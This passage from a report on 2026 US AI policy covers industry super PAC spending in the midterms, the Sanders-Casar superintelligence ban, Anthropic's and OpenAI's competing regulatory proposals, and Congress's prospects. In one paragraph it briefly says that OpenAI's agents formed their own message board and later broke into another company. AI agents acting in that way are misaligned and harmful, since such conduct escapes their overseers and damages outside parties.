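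The administration moved closest to the bill in November, when it used export controls to restrict foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. But the bill pairs export controls with a halt at home, while Trump wants the controls in order to win the race. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks, but these have not yet produced the international limits Casar wants.

### The industry's money

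The AI industry had hoped to elect a Congress that favored light regulation. Leading the Future, its largest political group, also wants a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. By June it had raised more than $100 million and joined nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million.

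Casar aimed his call to refuse this money at his own party, because the group also supported Democrats. By August it had spent more than $1 million each on four of them, including Melissa Bean, who beat a progressive in an Illinois primary, and Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman. According to Common Dreams, Casar predicted the donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose super PAC spends millions against Democrats who criticise Israel's government. He argued that Democrats who stood with the public on AI would win over voters even if they lost some of the money.

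A candidate has only limited power to refuse, though. A super PAC buys its own advertisements rather than giving money to candidates, and the law forbids it to coordinate them with a campaign. A Democrat can reject the group's endorsement and ask it to stay away, but it can advertise anyway. The money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation.

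The industry was also divided. A second network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The two sides' biggest fight was in June over Alex Bores, who wrote one of the state AI safety laws and later spoke at the assembly. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A supporter of regulation therefore still won, although Leading the Future's spending may have frightened other candidates. Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI.

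After the primaries, the group became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Bot Mutiny reported that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

### What the elections showed

The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group's Republican arm also spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint in western Montana, one of the Republican seats that new members of Casar's caucus won.

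The overall record is easy to misread because most of the money came from cryptocurrency groups. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, including Public First's money for candidates who wanted stronger rules. The cryptocurrency industry also suffered the worst defeat, when its $64 million campaign failed to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

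A high success rate would not have meant much either. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Spending on safe seats can earn the winners' gratitude, but it does not change who sits in Congress.

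On 5 November the Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The results partly support this claim. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. These votes are better evidence than the candidate races, because voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win.

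But a voter can reject a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. The votes could slow the companies slightly, since frontier models need data centres, and may have done more to restrain the race that autumn than anything Congress did. However, a company can still build in another county or state, and none of these voters voted to ban any kind of AI.

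The results for Republican candidates are harder to fit with the institute's claim. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including those Public First backed because they wanted safeguards. If AI had decided these races, the Republicans on the popular side of the issue should have done better. More likely, voters were punishing the president's party. The losses are a problem for a movement that hopes to unite left and right, because Casar needs Republican votes to override a veto and the elections removed some of the Republicans most likely to provide them.

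The institute had also set itself a higher goal than winning elections, which was to get strong federal safety standards. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, who issued the November statement, had welcomed a new California law a year earlier. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) said that states would have to keep filling the void until strong federal standards existed. By December 2026 there were still none.

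It is more certain that the industry lost confidence in its political strategy. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough to repeat its attack on Bores twice. After November, candidates had less reason to fear doing what Sanders had urged when he introduced the bill, when he told them they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

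### Anthropic writes a law, twice

As regulation became more likely, the companies tried to shape it. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model testers would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

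The court test was the draft's biggest weakness. When OpenAI's staff first noticed their agents' message board in May, no lawyer could have proved that a catastrophe was imminent. By July the agents had broken into another company. Because AI can change this much in weeks, a law that requires imminent danger would often apply too late.

Amodei published a stricter plan on 30 November. As set out by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, it would require:

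- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- tests by government agencies or by organisations that they license
- evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no humans involved
- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

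The plan corrects two of the faults that critics found in the October draft. Testers would need a licence, and the government could block a model through an administrative process without first persuading a judge that disaster was near. The government could also block training and internal use, not just public release.

Amodei suggested that the speed limit could be a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. In the earlier example, the first model needs twelve months to develop its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. A 14-day wait would lengthen the first step by only about 4 percent. By the seventh generation, the research would take less than six days, so the wait would more than triple the time between models. If each model could be developed only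 with the help of the one before it, there could be no more than 26 generations a year.

The rule would therefore have little effect today but a much larger one in a runaway process. Even then, 26 new generations a year would be far too many for people to study properly, and older models could keep working during each wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

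Anthropic made one larger sacrifice when it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Two months is a substantial delay at the current pace of progress. But the delay was voluntary, and Amodei himself argued that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

### OpenAI proposes a moving limit

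On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

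Any such limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives each correct word a probability, p₁ to p_N, before seeing it, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, if a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

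Unlike the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, this measure would still catch a model that better algorithms had made more capable without more computing. But on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

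Kaplan's objections are convincing, and they apply to OpenAI's own agents. Those agents were dangerous because they were skilled and persistent at long tasks, which a test of text prediction would measure poorly. Even so, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI. The exchange moved the two rivals from general appeals for a slowdown to an argument about a particular number. Amodei's fifth principle cannot work until somebody settles on such a number.

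### How the plans differ from the bill

All the company plans would permit superintelligence if its developers could show that it was safe. The bill would not:

| Plan | Who decides? | What triggers a stop? | Is the limit permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress, then a new federal department | Superintelligence, a listed warning sign or, during the pause, a large training run | The ban is, the pause is not |
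| Khanna's plan | Congress | AI that improves itself | No, it lasts until federal safeguards exist |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | No, it would apply to individual models |
| Amodei's principles | The government | An unacceptable risk, or progress above a speed limit | No permanent ceiling on ability |
| OpenAI's proposal | AI companies, by agreement | Reaching a limit without adequate safeguards | No, the limits would rise |

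Amodei's principles are closer to the bill than OpenAI's proposal is, because they would give the government power to stop a company against its will. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that disliked a limit could leave the agreement. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so even this voluntary agreement would probably need the government's help.

Amodei still rejects the central idea of the bill. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Anthropic would be judging its own main product with a great deal of money at stake.

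Casar answered on 1 December that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). AI safety experts also warned that Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress. A regulator under that plan could also block a model that nobody could control, but the two men disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model can be controlled. The bill would ban superintelligence however safe it seemed, while Amodei's plan would let a company proceed unless a regulator found the risk unacceptable. The public's safety would then depend on tests that can miss dangerous behaviour.

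Amodei also failed to win over many others. In a statement the Future of Life Institute had published on 18 November, leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. From the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had been poorly received outside his own company. Amodei is asking for more regulation than most of his industry wants, but he is also building the technology that his critics want to stop.

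### The votes in the new Congress

A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer said Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority of the new Democratic majority" and were working on comprehensive legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, expects the Democrats to focus on national security and AI that can hack banks and governments, and perhaps to revive a national privacy law. None of these priorities would require a halt to frontier development.

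Even a modest bill will need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate and Democrats will have 56 seats. Trump could also veto it. Parthasarathy thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. He thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is possible but unlikely.

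Recursive self-improvement is the most promising subject for a compromise. Khanna and Casar want to ban it, Amodei wants to limit its speed, and the Future of Life Institute called in September for immediate limits on it. Democrats could attach a narrow rule to legislation that Trump wants, such as the annual defence policy bill, which would make a veto harder for him. They would first have to choose between forbidding the practice and slowing it down, and the proposed measures range from a 14-day wait to a prison sentence.

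In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).
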